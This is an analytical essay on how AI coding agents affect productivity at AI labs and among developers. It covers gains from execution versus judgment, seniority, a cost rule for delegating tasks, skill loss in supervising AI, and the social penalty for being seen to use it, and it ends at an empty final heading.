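The November release of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards, is more informative about where the weakness lies. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, solved two open problems in black hole physics and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. These are impressive results, but formalising a proof starts from a goal that somebody else has set, and an open problem is usually one that people have already identified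 as worth solving.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the new system card on an exercise in which teams of experts worked on biology problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But the card also describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and treated small variations on existing work as more novel than they were. It was very good at reviewing literature and running analyses, but poor at judging which technical details mattered.

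The model may not have exactly the same faults when it works on its own training code as it does in biology. AI researchers can often test an idea within hours, whereas biologists may need weeks in a laboratory, so a model has more chances to learn from its mistakes in AI research. But overrating the novelty of an idea would be a problem in any field where someone has to choose which ideas to test. The model saved nearly twice as much work as Opus 5.5, yet the card describes its failures of judgment as much like those of earlier models.

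Judgment is also harder to test than execution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers and may not carry over to messier work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The gap in judgment could therefore be closing faster or more slowly than the published tests suggest.

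Some observers expect this gap to close soon. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) Anthropic thinks research taste may be another ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, like explaining jokes. The rise from 51% to 64% in the next-step test fits that view, though it was measured on the kind of moment that suits the models best.

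### Teams whose work is mostly judgment

For now, a team's gain from AI depends heavily on how it divides its time between execution and judgment. Suppose AI makes execution ten times faster and does nothing for judgment. An engineer who spent 80 of every 100 hours on execution can now do the same work in 28 hours, a gain of about 3.6x. A scientist who spent 40 of every 100 hours on execution needs 64 hours, a gain of about 1.6x. If execution became instant, the engineer's gain would rise to 5x, but the scientist's only to about 1.7x. Better coding agents would therefore save this scientist little additional time unless they also helped with judgment or changed how the scientist works.

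When experiments take almost no human time, a scientist can run rough versions of five ideas instead of arguing about which one is best. Some judgment becomes unnecessary because trying everything takes less effort than choosing. This works well when each experiment is small and has a clear result, but badly when an experiment uses a large part of the lab's computing power or when someone has to study each result for a day to decide whether the effect is real.

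Anthropic argues that judgment matters less to overall progress than people tend to think, because big new ideas in AI arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, even a team of scientists would gain a great deal from AI that only did the routine part, because each person could steer far more work. But Anthropic also reports in the same essay that its employees, working with highly capable models, now come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue. Choosing among them has become a bigger part of the job because AI has made them easier to carry out.

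A research department can increase its AI use 56-fold without AI having taken over the research, because a scientist who delegates all the coding and none of the thinking will still generate a huge number of tokens. Anthropic's pre-training team used more than half its Claude Code sessions for new features, including many extra experiments. The value of those experiments depends on how well the researchers chose them, which a count of transcripts doesn't measure.

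## Do senior or junior staff use AI more and gain more?

At the companies that buy OpenAI's products, AI use is highest among early-career employees and falls with seniority. Juniors don't necessarily gain most, though. A junior engineer might spend all day fixing small bugs with an agent, while a senior colleague uses one for an hour and finishes a redesign. Who uses AI more, what each group uses it for and who gains more per hour of use are separate questions with different answers.

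"Senior" can mean high rank, many years of programming, or deep knowledge of the task. These often go together, but not always, and the studies below measure different ones.

### Who uses AI more

The finding about early-career workers comes from OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, a 2026 report on the company's business customers. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that six months after adoption, early-career employees were sending 13 more messages a week than executives. The figure comes from records of millions of conversations. OpenAI says that in many earlier surveys, leaders and executives had reported more use.

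Message counts are a poor measure of AI use once agents are involved, however. An executive may send one message to have an agent compile a board report, while a new graduate who asks ChatGPT to explain an error and then asks three follow-up questions sends four.

Johnston and colleagues found that the agent Codex's share of the average person's output tokens rose at every level of seniority at OpenAI's business customers. Senior staff are therefore moving from chatbots to agents too, but the result doesn't show who generates more text, so it is compatible with juniors sending the most messages. Neither finding covers OpenAI's own staff.

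Senior engineers at Microsoft were slightly quicker to try a coding agent. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) followed tens of thousands of the company's engineers in early 2026, when it was rolling out Claude Code and Copilot CLI, a coding agent from its subsidiary GitHub. In any given week, the odds of trying Copilot CLI for the first time were 13–14% lower for junior engineers than for mid-level engineers, and about 22% higher for engineers one level above mid-level. Managers did not clearly differ from mid-level engineers.

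These gaps are small. If 3% of the mid-level engineers who had not yet tried the tool tried it in a given week, about 2.6% of the juniors and 3.6% of the seniors who had not yet tried it would have done so too. Seniority was also a poor predictor of who kept using the tool, and colleagues' use predicted first use far better than seniority did.

An older study found that newcomers used AI more. Daniotti et al. (2026), writing in *Science*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions on the code-sharing site GitHub and applied it to contributions that about 160,000 developers made between 2019 and 2024. In the United States, people who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the longest-standing users. Years on GitHub are only a proxy for experience, since experienced programmers can also be new to the site.

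Differences between the tools may explain why newcomers led on GitHub but juniors lagged at Microsoft. In 2024 most people used code completion or a chatbot, which take little effort to start using. A command-line agent requires more of its user, and several engineers Microsoft surveyed thought it suited experienced developers better.

### What each level uses it for

OpenAI staff at different levels use Codex for different work. Johnston and colleagues sorted the text Codex generated by task type and by the user's apparent seniority. Individual contributors (staff who manage nobody) devoted a relatively large share to engineering operations, a category separate from writing new code. Managers and executives devoted more to tasks that involved collaborating with others.

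At OpenAI's business customers, writing code was especially prominent among early-career workers and contractors, while managers and executives had Codex produce more documents. But engineering operations was the largest category at most levels, and Johnston and colleagues warn against concluding that juniors use agents to code and seniors use them to manage. Counting tokens also probably understates managerial work, because coding generates much more text.

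Some managers are using agents to get back into programming. Reock (2026) reports in *AI Impact Report* that engineering managers were shipping four times as much code as six months earlier. Reock works for DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' productivity, and the figures come from more than 400 companies. Most managers presumably started from a low base and still write much less code than a typical engineer, but a similar change at a lab would make it harder to divide its staff into coders and supervisors.

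Different tasks make gains harder to compare, because an hour an engineer saves on tests may not be worth the same as an hour a director saves on a weekly update.

### No breakdown from the labs

As of December 2026, no AI lab has published how much the people who build its models gain from AI at each level of seniority. Anthropic collected the data to attempt this in August 2025, when its questionnaire asked respondents how much more they got done with Claude, along with their years of software engineering experience, number of direct reports and start date. It published the gains without splitting them by any of those three.

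The survey was probably too small to divide respondents finely by experience. If its 132 respondents were split into five bands, each band would average about 26 people, including fewer than four of the "power users" who said they had more than doubled their output. Anthropic could still have compared people with more than ten years' experience to those with less.

Microsoft has come closest to publishing such a breakdown. It trains its own AI models, but the engineers in its study work on a wide range of products, and presumably few of them build frontier models.

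### When juniors seemed to gain most

Experiments with early tools seemed to show that AI mainly helps beginners. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked developers to write a simple web server as fast as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot, then a code-completion tool, finished 55.8% faster, and the results suggested that Copilot could help people move into software careers.

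*Sea Change in Software Development* (2023), an analysis of Copilot's users, found larger benefits for less experienced developers. It measured benefit by the rate at which developers accepted Copilot's suggestions. It defined "less experienced" as less active than the median developer in the sample, so a principal engineer who was busy with meetings could have counted as less experienced.

Research on other kinds of work found a similar pattern. In an article about an OpenAI report, VentureBeat describes several studies in which AI had an "equalizing effect", helping weaker performers catch up with stronger ones. It adds that this may hold only among people who use AI regularly.

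It makes sense that completion would help beginners, because it supplies function names and syntax that they would otherwise look up and that experienced programmers already know. The suggestions are also short, so even a beginner can often tell whether one works by running it.

Gains in real workplaces were modest by current standards. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the *Science* paper, cites field experiments in which developers made about 13.6% more commits (saved changes to code) and completed tasks 26% faster.

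The published version of Daniotti et al. found that experienced developers had gained more even before agents became common. It compared each American developer's output in quarters when they used more AI with quarters when they used less. Going from no AI to the average level of use at the end of 2024, when AI wrote 29% of functions, was associated with a 3.6% rise in commits. Senior developers accounted for the entire increase, and their own commits rose 6.2%. Early-career developers used AI more but showed no statistically significant gain.

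This conflicts with the experiments less than it appears to. Peng and colleagues timed a set task, whereas Daniotti et al. counted what people chose to contribute to open-source projects. A junior developer could finish each task sooner without contributing more. The classifier's mistakes also tend to shrink the estimated gains, so Daniotti et al. could have missed a small benefit for juniors. Daniotti et al. suggest that senior developers are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its errors.

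### What agents changed

A coding agent may change a dozen files before its user sees anything, so the user has to describe the job well at the start and judge a large piece of work at the end. One developer in Microsoft's survey thought the tools suited senior people, who can give an agent manageable pieces of work and check each one, but doubted that juniors, who "don't know what they don't know", could use them as effectively.

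Agents also work while their user does something else. A principal-level engineer at Microsoft said that a coding assignment often took five to ten prompts to clarify, plus several more to deal with errors. Each round took 10 to 15 minutes, so the clarifications alone would take between 50 minutes and two and a half hours. The engineer did not mind, because they could spend that time in meetings or reviewing other people's work. Code completion only helps while someone is programming, so agents opened up gains for senior staff who rarely have a few hours free to program.

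But agents let juniors take on whole tasks too, and the data from early 2026 do not show seniors' advantage growing. In DX's figures for the end of 2025, staff-level engineers (those ranked above "senior") who used AI daily saved more time than any other group. A quarter later, among daily users, juniors were saving 4.9 hours a week and staff-level engineers 4.8.

Reock presents this as juniors taking the lead, but the difference is six minutes a week. DX had also expanded its dataset by more than 40% since the previous report, so part of the change may come from a different mix of companies. It is safer to conclude that daily users at both levels save about the same amount of time. DX has a commercial interest in persuading companies to measure AI's effects, but that gives it no obvious reason to favour juniors over seniors.

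At Microsoft, mid-level engineers gained less from AI agents than more junior engineers and more senior managers did. Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared each engineer's weeks with a command-line agent to the same engineer's weeks without one. Mid-level engineers merged 21% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days. Gains were also smaller for people who had been at Microsoft for 5–15 years than for newer or longer-serving staff. Recent hires showed a very large gain, but Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat it with caution because new staff would have been speeding up anyway as they learned the job.

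Comparing people with themselves over time controls for lasting differences in skill but not for changes in task difficulty, and engineers may use agents most in weeks when their tasks are easy. Percentages can also make gains look large for people who write little code. For example, if a manager merges one pull request a fortnight, the minimum for inclusion in the analysis, a 40% gain is one extra pull request every five weeks. A 21% gain for a mid-level engineer who merges three a week is about three extra in the same period.

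### Returns to expertise

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the largest study of skill and agents, does not use job titles. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. These were users in general, not Anthropic's staff.

Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether the user mostly corrected Claude or the reverse. The rating applied only to the task in that session. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust would count as a beginner, while an accountant who had never used Python would count as an expert if they knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce and noticed when it mishandled an unusual case.

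Claude also judged whether the person had achieved their goal. To count as a "verified success", a session also needed firm evidence, such as passing tests, committed code that matched the request, or the user saying it had worked. Anthropic left out sessions with no clear goal. It then compared sessions from the same month that involved the same kind of work, subject and estimated value, and separated users in software jobs from everyone else.

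| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% for experts |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement comes between the novice and intermediate levels of expertise. A working knowledge of the problem seems to be enough for most of the benefit, and mastery adds only a little more.

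Understanding the problem mattered more than being a programmer. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Managers did slightly better than software engineers. This may be because directing an agent resembles directing people, but Anthropic points out that managers may instead be more likely to say when they got what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success.

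Experts also got more work out of each instruction, a difference that message counts don't capture. A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert. Much of this gap reflects differences in the work and the people. After Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% and 63%.

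One weakness is that Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. When a session goes well, Claude has less reason to correct the user, who may then look more expert than they are. Requiring hard evidence protects the success rating from this problem, but not the expertise rating.

A more basic limitation is that Anthropic's results show who can get an agent to finish a job, but not whose work improves most compared with having no AI. Experts would also succeed more often without AI, so their higher success rate doesn't show that they gain more from it. An expert who finishes in one hour a script that would have taken two by hand gains an hour. A novice who could never have written the script may succeed only one time in seven, but a success gives them a script they would not otherwise have.

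### Why the gains might differ

One explanation for large gains among juniors is that they have more to learn from AI. A senior engineer at Anthropic said in the 2025 interviews that the tools were making junior engineers more productive and bolder in their choice of projects. Another was sad that juniors asked them fewer questions, but thought juniors got better answers and learned faster. Senior colleagues also gain because they spend less time answering questions, and a survey of juniors' own productivity would miss this. The explanation is hard to reconcile with the GitHub data, where early-career developers showed no clear gain. Some engineers also worry that relying on AI will stop juniors from developing their own skills.

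The Claude Code results support a different explanation, that seniors are better at specifying and checking work. A security engineer at Anthropic described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a very talented junior might suggest. It took experience to see the problem. But if most of the benefit comes with a working knowledge of the task, beginners should gain less than everyone else, while engineers with eight years' experience should gain about as much as those with twenty. Labs probably employ few people who are novices at their main job. But many of their staff are novices at something else they now try with AI, such as a researcher building a web interface, and seniority helps little with those tasks.

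In its May 2026 survey, METR found that people with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains in the value of their work, though this may partly be because people who find AI useful are more likely to keep using it. Respondents had been programming for 12 years on average but had used coding agents for only seven months, so a junior who started early could have more practice with agents than a principal engineer.

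Finally, seniors spend less of their time on code, which could explain why they save no more hours than juniors even if they use agents better. If a junior's weekly coding would take 25 hours by hand and a staff engineer's would take 12, savings of 4.9 and 4.8 hours would be about 20% and 40% respectively. The staff engineer would gain twice as much per hour of coding, but the two would look nearly identical in DX's data. This is only a possibility, since DX's savings may not all come from coding, but it means that hours saved per week cannot show who gains more per hour of use.

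LeadDev's *What 15 million Gemini conversations tell us about AI at work* (2026) summarises two scenarios described by Google's researchers: a "catch-up" scenario, in which less experienced workers close the gap with experts, and a "runaway" scenario, in which people who are already ahead benefit most. LeadDev reports that Google's usage data lean towards the runaway scenario, but the data measure how much people use AI, not what they achieve with it. They also exclude Google's paid business products, where much professional engineering happens.

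The evidence on coding agents is somewhat more favorable to juniors. They already use AI a great deal, and the largest improvement in Anthropic's data comes from moving past the novice level at a task, which takes much less time than becoming an expert.

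## Why do some skilled engineers and researchers decline to use AI?

Few skilled programmers still refuse to use AI at all, but most do some tasks without it. The two choices need separate explanations. An engineer who has an agent write all the tests but designs the system alone may be dividing the work sensibly. Those who never use AI may lack permission, dislike supervising it, worry about what colleagues will think, or object to it on principle.

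### How many refuse altogether

The newest large survey, by the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow (2026), received 30,903 responses. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) reports that 83% of respondents used at least one AI tool at work, which leaves about 17% who used none.

Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) puts the share of developers using AI tools at 44% in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, so the share of non-users fell from 56% to 21%. The further fall to 17% in 2026 is less certain because the survey question changed. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that the 2026 survey asked about AI in people's "role at work" instead of their "development process", and had them tick the kinds of tools they used. Stack Overflow also recruits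 respondents mainly through its own site, blog and email list. Developers who now ask a chatbot instead of visiting the site are less likely to see the survey, so it may overstate how many people avoid AI.

JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) gives a lower figure. JetBrains, which sells programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 and weighted the answers to represent developers worldwide. It found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly. The other 10% must include some people who use agents less often or only use a chatbot, so fewer than 10% refused to use AI at all.

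One smaller survey seems to show refusal rising, but its 2025 figure is probably mislabelled. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), based on 1,100 responses from April, reports that 21% of people use no AI-assisted tools, up from 14% in 2025. In its chart, another 37% of people in 2025 used AI tools other than agents. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) describes the same 2025 answers the other way round, with 37.9% not planning to use agents and 13.8% using AI only to suggest or complete code. If ADTmag is right, the 14% were AI users and there is no evidence of a rise.

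Steve Yegge's claim that 20% of engineers refuse AI is therefore a little high for the industry, but not absurd. These surveys don't separate people who refuse AI from people who have no use for it or whose employer bans it. Many non-users may not feel strongly about it, since only 6.9% of respondents to Stack Overflow's question about attitudes were "very unfavorable" to AI at work. Refusal is probably much rarer inside the labs, because almost everyone at OpenAI uses Codex in a given week.

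### What people keep for themselves

Keeping some tasks from AI is far more common than declining to use it altogether. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, more than half of respondents said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work to Claude. Anthropic notes that respondents may have interpreted the phrase differently, and that some may have counted only tasks that needed no checking. In the 53 interviews, people consistently kept high-level thinking for themselves, as well as design decisions that depended on taste or knowledge of the organisation.

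These boundaries move as people come to trust the tool. One engineer compared Claude to Google Maps, which they first used only for unfamiliar routes and later for the daily commute too. With Claude, they started by delegating SQL, a database language they didn't know, while still writing all their own Python. By the time of the interview, they used Claude for both.

Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of developers surveyed used AI to write code in areas they knew well and 61% used it for debugging. Only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot production systems, the live systems that customers depend on. Some of the other 80% never work on production systems, so not all of them are choosing not to use AI. The answers about communication are clearer evidence of choice, since 46% said they did not use AI for it and did not plan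 to, as Ardan Labs reports.

Many people also keep back the supervision. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own.

### A rule for handing work over

Often, an expert who keeps a task back is simply saving time. Handing a task over takes time to explain it and time to check the result. If the result is unusable, the engineer still has to do the whole task by hand. It is therefore worth handing over a task when:

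**time to explain + time to check < chance of a usable result × time to do it by hand**

The right-hand side is the amount of work by hand that the engineer can expect to avoid.

Suppose a task takes 10 minutes to explain to an AI and 15 to check, and the AI has a 70% chance of producing something usable. If the task would take an engineer 60 minutes by hand, delegating it takes 25 minutes and avoids an expected 42 minutes of work, so it is worth delegating. An expert who could do the task in 20 minutes would avoid only 14, and so is faster doing it by hand. With these numbers, delegating saves time on average only if the task would take more than about 36 minutes by hand.

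The same bug could take a newcomer to a codebase 60 minutes to fix and its main author 20, so the newcomer might be right to use AI and the author right to fix it alone. The author would probably check the AI's result faster too, but even if checking took five minutes instead of 15, the total of 15 minutes would still exceed 14. Similarly, one Anthropic engineer said it is often faster to do familiar work oneself, and another rarely used Claude for anything that would take less than 10 minutes.

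This calculation assumes that the engineer can do something else while the AI works. If the AI needed 30 minutes on the 60-minute task and the engineer had to sit and steer it, the engineer's time would rise from 25 minutes to 55, and delegating would no longer save time on average. An agent that can run unattended removes those 30 minutes. It also makes much larger tasks worth delegating. If a task would take 16 hours by hand, an engineer could spend an hour explaining it and three hours checking the result. Even with only a 50% chance of success, those four hours would replace an average of eight hours of manual work.

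A more reliable model also helps, but not enough to make the expert's 20-minute task worth handing over. Raising the chance of success from 70% to 95% lowers the break-even point from 36 minutes to about 26, and even a model that never failed would not be worth using if the expert still spent 25 minutes explaining and checking. Those steps have to get shorter. If the agent already had the information it needed about the codebase, instructions might take only two minutes, and automatic tests might cut checking to five. The expert should then hand over the task even at the old success rate, spending seven minutes to save an expected 14.

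The rule assumes that checking catches every failure and that a failed attempt is worthless, although a bad first draft can still save some work. It also counts only time spent today and leaves out whether the engineer enjoys the task or learns from it.

### Knowledge the model lacks

Explaining a task to a model takes longer when the engineer knows a lot that the model doesn't. One person at Anthropic called this the "cold start problem" and thought it was probably the biggest obstacle to using Claude. They knew a great deal about how their team's code worked, and found it easier to do the task themselves than to spend a long time refining a prompt. In METR's early-2025 experiment, AI slowed developers down, possibly for similar reasons. The developers knew their code very well, and the codebases were large and complicated.

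Some skilled engineers and researchers decline to use AI partly because they know their systems well. The longer someone has worked on a system, the more unwritten knowledge they have to explain to an assistant, and the less time they need to do the task by hand.

Better tools can remove much of this problem. An agent can read the codebase itself, and saved instructions let an engineer explain the team's habits just once. A stronger model will also work out more from the code. But some knowledge isn't in the code, such as the reason for a decision two engineers made in a corridor, and a model can't read it unless somebody writes it down. When Stack Overflow asked where people look for specific answers, 72% named the people they work with, compared with 63% for the code and 60% for documentation.

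### Costly checking

One Anthropic employee found Claude "absolutely amazing" for tasks where checking the output took much less effort than creating it. Many developers seem to agree. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 48% said they trusted AI output when they could easily verify it. Another 12% did not trust it for most work tasks, and only 7% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions.

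A programmer can check a chart by looking at it, or a bug fix by running a test that used to fail. Checking a subtle change to how a model trains can take longer than making it, because the code may run without errors and still give a misleading result. People other than the user may have to do some of the checking. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Atlassian in which engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output.

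Better tools help most when they can do the checking, as automatic tests do. Better models make fewer errors, so people can reasonably check less. But rare mistakes can be harder to find than common ones, because a reviewer who has just approved 50 good changes may not read the 51st carefully. Neither better tools nor better models will make checking easy when nobody knows what the right answer looks like, which is common in research.

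### High stakes

Throwaway code needs little checking. One person at Anthropic delegated this kind of debugging and research code directly to Claude, but handled anything conceptually difficult themselves.

The hand-over rule can account for stakes by including the expected time spent repairing errors that checking misses. For the 60-minute task, handing over saves 17 minutes on average. Suppose an AI-written version is two percentage points more likely than a handwritten one to contain a hidden error, and the error takes 20 hours to repair. This adds 24 minutes to the expected time, more than handing over saves, so the engineer should do the task by hand. If the repair would take only 10 minutes, the addition is 12 seconds and the engineer can ignore it.

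Better models make fewer errors, and better tools can limit the damage when errors do happen. For example, tools can confine an agent to an isolated copy of a system or require permission before it changes anything important. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 60% of respondents blocked agents from making unapproved changes. If models and tools both improve enough, most engineers could probably delegate most risky work. But someone would still be responsible for the outcome, and an engineer may not want to be responsible for code they don't fully understand.

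People who worry about AI's errors don't necessarily refuse to use it. In the same survey, 80% of software architects had concerns about the accuracy of agents, compared with 61% of full-stack developers. But 52% of the architects used agents daily and only 4% used no AI, compared with 40% and 21% of the developers. There were few architects in the sample (their usage percentages would all fit a group of 27), so the exact percentages are unreliable. Still, it makes sense that people who use agents every day would see more of their mistakes.

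### Enjoyment of the work

Some people at Anthropic do certain tasks themselves because they enjoy them. One said the more excited they were about a task, the less likely they were to use Claude for it. Another, who had been programming for 25 years, said feeling competent at it was a core part of their professional satisfaction. A third thought spending the day prompting Claude was much less fun than putting on some music and writing the code.

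Others were surprised by how little they missed writing code by hand. One had always thought they enjoyed writing code, but discovered they enjoyed what they got out of it. Another missed the calm concentration of reorganising code by hand, but was glad to give it up to get more done.

Enjoyment affects which tasks people delegate, but it isn't the deciding factor for most tasks. Anthropic's respondents said that, on average, they would not have enjoyed 44% of the work they did with Claude, so they must also have used it for many tasks they would have enjoyed or at least not minded.

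Some engineers decline to use AI because they enjoy doing the work themselves. Better models and tools will not remove this reason, but they will increase the time lost by acting on it. An engineer who spends an hour on an enjoyable task that would take 50 minutes with AI loses 10 minutes. If AI improves until the task takes five minutes, the engineer loses 55, and a manager is more likely to notice.

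### Losing the skill to supervise

The most serious argument for holding back is that relying more on AI may make engineers worse at supervising it, which Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". To use AI safely, an engineer has to notice when it is wrong. Engineers learn to do this by writing and debugging code, and they get less practice when AI does that work.

The interviews describe how the loss might happen. An engineer who tracks down a hard bug by hand reads a lot of irrelevant code and documentation, and gradually learns how the system works. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the engineer learns only about the bug. Another employee used to explore every setting of a new tool, but now asked AI how to use it and could no longer answer colleagues' questions from memory.

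Engineers can't detect this loss of skill by applying the hand-over rule. Suppose the engineer with the 60-minute task delegates this kind of work for two years and gets rusty. The task would now take 90 minutes by hand, and checking takes 30 minutes instead of 15. Handing it over takes 40 minutes and avoids an expected 63 minutes of manual work, so it looks even more worthwhile than before. But the average time to finish the task, including the 30% of cases where the AI fails, has risen from 43 minutes to 67. The engineer is now slower with AI than they once were without it, even though handing over the task was the quickest choice every day.

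That example unrealistically assumes that the AI doesn't improve in two years. If its success rate rose to 95%, the rusty engineer would need about 45 minutes on average and would lose only a little of the original gain. The outcome depends on whether models improve faster than their supervisors get worse.

Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much to worry about losing their skills. One admitted that their skills were fading but expected to recover them if needed. Another thought that testing ideas faster had helped them learn. A third objected that people who worry about getting rusty are assuming that coding will one day go back to how it was. Several compared AI to the high-level programming languages that freed earlier programmers from managing memory by hand. One of them added that most programmers had lost a deep understanding of memory as a result.

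The comparison with compilers is only partly reassuring, because AI assistants are not yet as reliable. A compiler, which translates code into instructions for the machine, almost never makes a mistake, so programmers can safely forget what it does. The interviews also recorded people's impressions of their own skills, but Anthropic did not test those skills, so the interviews don't show how quickly they fade or whether practice restores them.

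One senior engineer felt fairly safe because they mostly used AI when they already knew what the answer should look like. They had developed that ability by programming "the hard way", and thought they would have to make a deliberate effort to develop it if they were starting out now. Some engineers at Anthropic sometimes do a task without Claude to stay sharp, even when they know Claude could handle it.

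A model that needed no supervision would solve the problem of people losing the skills they need to check its work. Improvements short of that might make the problem worse for a while, because people would delegate more and practise less while still having to catch the remaining errors. Tools that explain their changes more clearly could help a little, but reading an explanation doesn't give people the same practice as working out the solution themselves.

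### Less contact with colleagues

One Anthropic employee said 80–90% of their questions now went to Claude. Another said they relied on their team 80% less because of Claude, though they still went to colleagues for the crucial remainder. About half of those interviewed had noticed no change in how their team worked together. Of those who had, some were glad not to take up a colleague's time, while others disliked hearing "have you asked Claude?" whenever they had a question.

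There are signs of the same change outside the labs. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes a 2025 Harvard Business School working paper indicating that AI can lead open-source developers to spend less time managing projects and more time writing code. Manuel Hoffmann, a co-author, said developers can now do more by themselves, so they need to interact with others less.

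Losing conversations with colleagues seems to be more a regret than a reason to refuse AI, because an engineer who gives up Claude doesn't get those conversations back while everyone else is still asking Claude. Better models would reduce contact further, since they could answer more of the questions people still ask each other. A team that wants its juniors to learn from its seniors will have to set aside time for it.

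### Limits on permitted tools

Some people who appear to decline AI have only declined the tools they are allowed to use. This may be true of some Google engineers without access to Claude Code. Such restrictions affect a minority in the wider industry. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 63% of full-stack developers disagreed that their employer's IT or security policies were a barrier to using agents. Across all respondents, 38% saw cost as a barrier, down from 53% a year earlier.

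A better tool helps someone who isn't allowed to use AI if it satisfies the security team, for instance by keeping confidential code on the company's own computers. Otherwise, management has to decide whether to allow AI use, however good the model is.

### The penalty for being seen to use AI

People may also avoid AI because it could make them look less capable. The best-known evidence comes from *Competence Penalty Is a Barrier to the Adoption of New Technology*, which covers 28,698 software engineers at a large technology company during 2024. Çıtak (2025) reports in *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* that the company had installed its own coding assistant, similar to GitHub Copilot, on every work computer and promoted it to everyone, and that internal tests had shown productivity gains of up to 30%.

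After a year, only 41% of the engineers had tried it, with men at 43% and women at 31%. In the first month, 9% of men and 5% of women had tried it, so the gap grew from four percentage points to 12. Engineers aged 32 or over were also three to five points less likely to try it than younger ones.

To find out why, the researchers ran an experiment with 1,026 participants, whom Hujber, in *Employee use and perceived impacts on their competence*, describes as engineers. All of them reviewed the same Python code. The researchers told each participant that a man or a woman had written it, with or without AI.

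| Effect of saying that the author had used AI | Change in competence rating (11-point scale) |
|---|---|
| All authors | −0.62 (from 6.80 to 6.18) |
| Male authors | −0.41 |
| Female authors | −0.83 |
| Female authors, rated by men who did not use AI | −1.79 |

Reviewers rated the code itself about the same either way, so they were marking down the person. They also thought women had contributed less to the AI-assisted code than men had (35% against 40%). The paper's explanation, quoted in HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’*, is that using technology "signals a lack of competence to perform the task independently".

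In a third study, the researchers asked 919 engineers whether their manager would think less of their coding ability if they used AI. Among those who expected almost no penalty, 61% had adopted AI, compared with 33% of those who expected a large one. This doesn't prove that fear kept people away, because engineers who already used AI may have found out that their manager didn't mind.

The penalty also cannot explain most of the low adoption. If women had tried the tool as often as men, total adoption would have been 43% instead of 41%. Few engineers expected a penalty for using AI, and the average answer was below two on a seven-point scale for both men and women. Even among those who expected almost no penalty, 39% had not adopted the tool.

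The tool may not have been very useful. The median man who tried it copied 34 lines of its code, and the median woman copied 15. That is very little for a professional engineer, even if some started late in the year. In LeadDev's *Are you paying the AI competence penalty?* (2025), AI researcher David Krueger raised a related objection, that the study ignores engineers' legitimate reservations about AI.

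It is unclear how much of the penalty remains in an AI lab in late 2026. Better models would not remove it directly, because reviewers gave lower ratings for AI use even when the code was identical. Wider use might, since reviewers who used AI themselves imposed no significant penalty, while those who didn't took off 0.90 points. There can be very few reviewers at OpenAI who don't use AI. Given what Meta expected of its staff, an engineer there had more reason to hide not using AI than using it.

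Disclosing AI use may still hurt someone's standing even when nearly everyone uses it. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* reports that 94% of American knowledge workers use AI at work. In its experiment with nearly 1,000 of them, participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a colleague for a prominent project if that colleague had disclosed using AI, even when the output was identical. The colleague was hypothetical, and the participants were office workers in general, so software teams may judge each other differently.

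The gap between men and women persists with newer tools. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds men use AI coding agents more* reports that social scientists with typically male names use coding agents more than twice as often as those with typically female names, even within the same discipline and career level. General AI use was fairly even between the two groups. Fear of being judged could explain the difference, but so could training, colleagues or the kind of research people do.

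### Objections of principle

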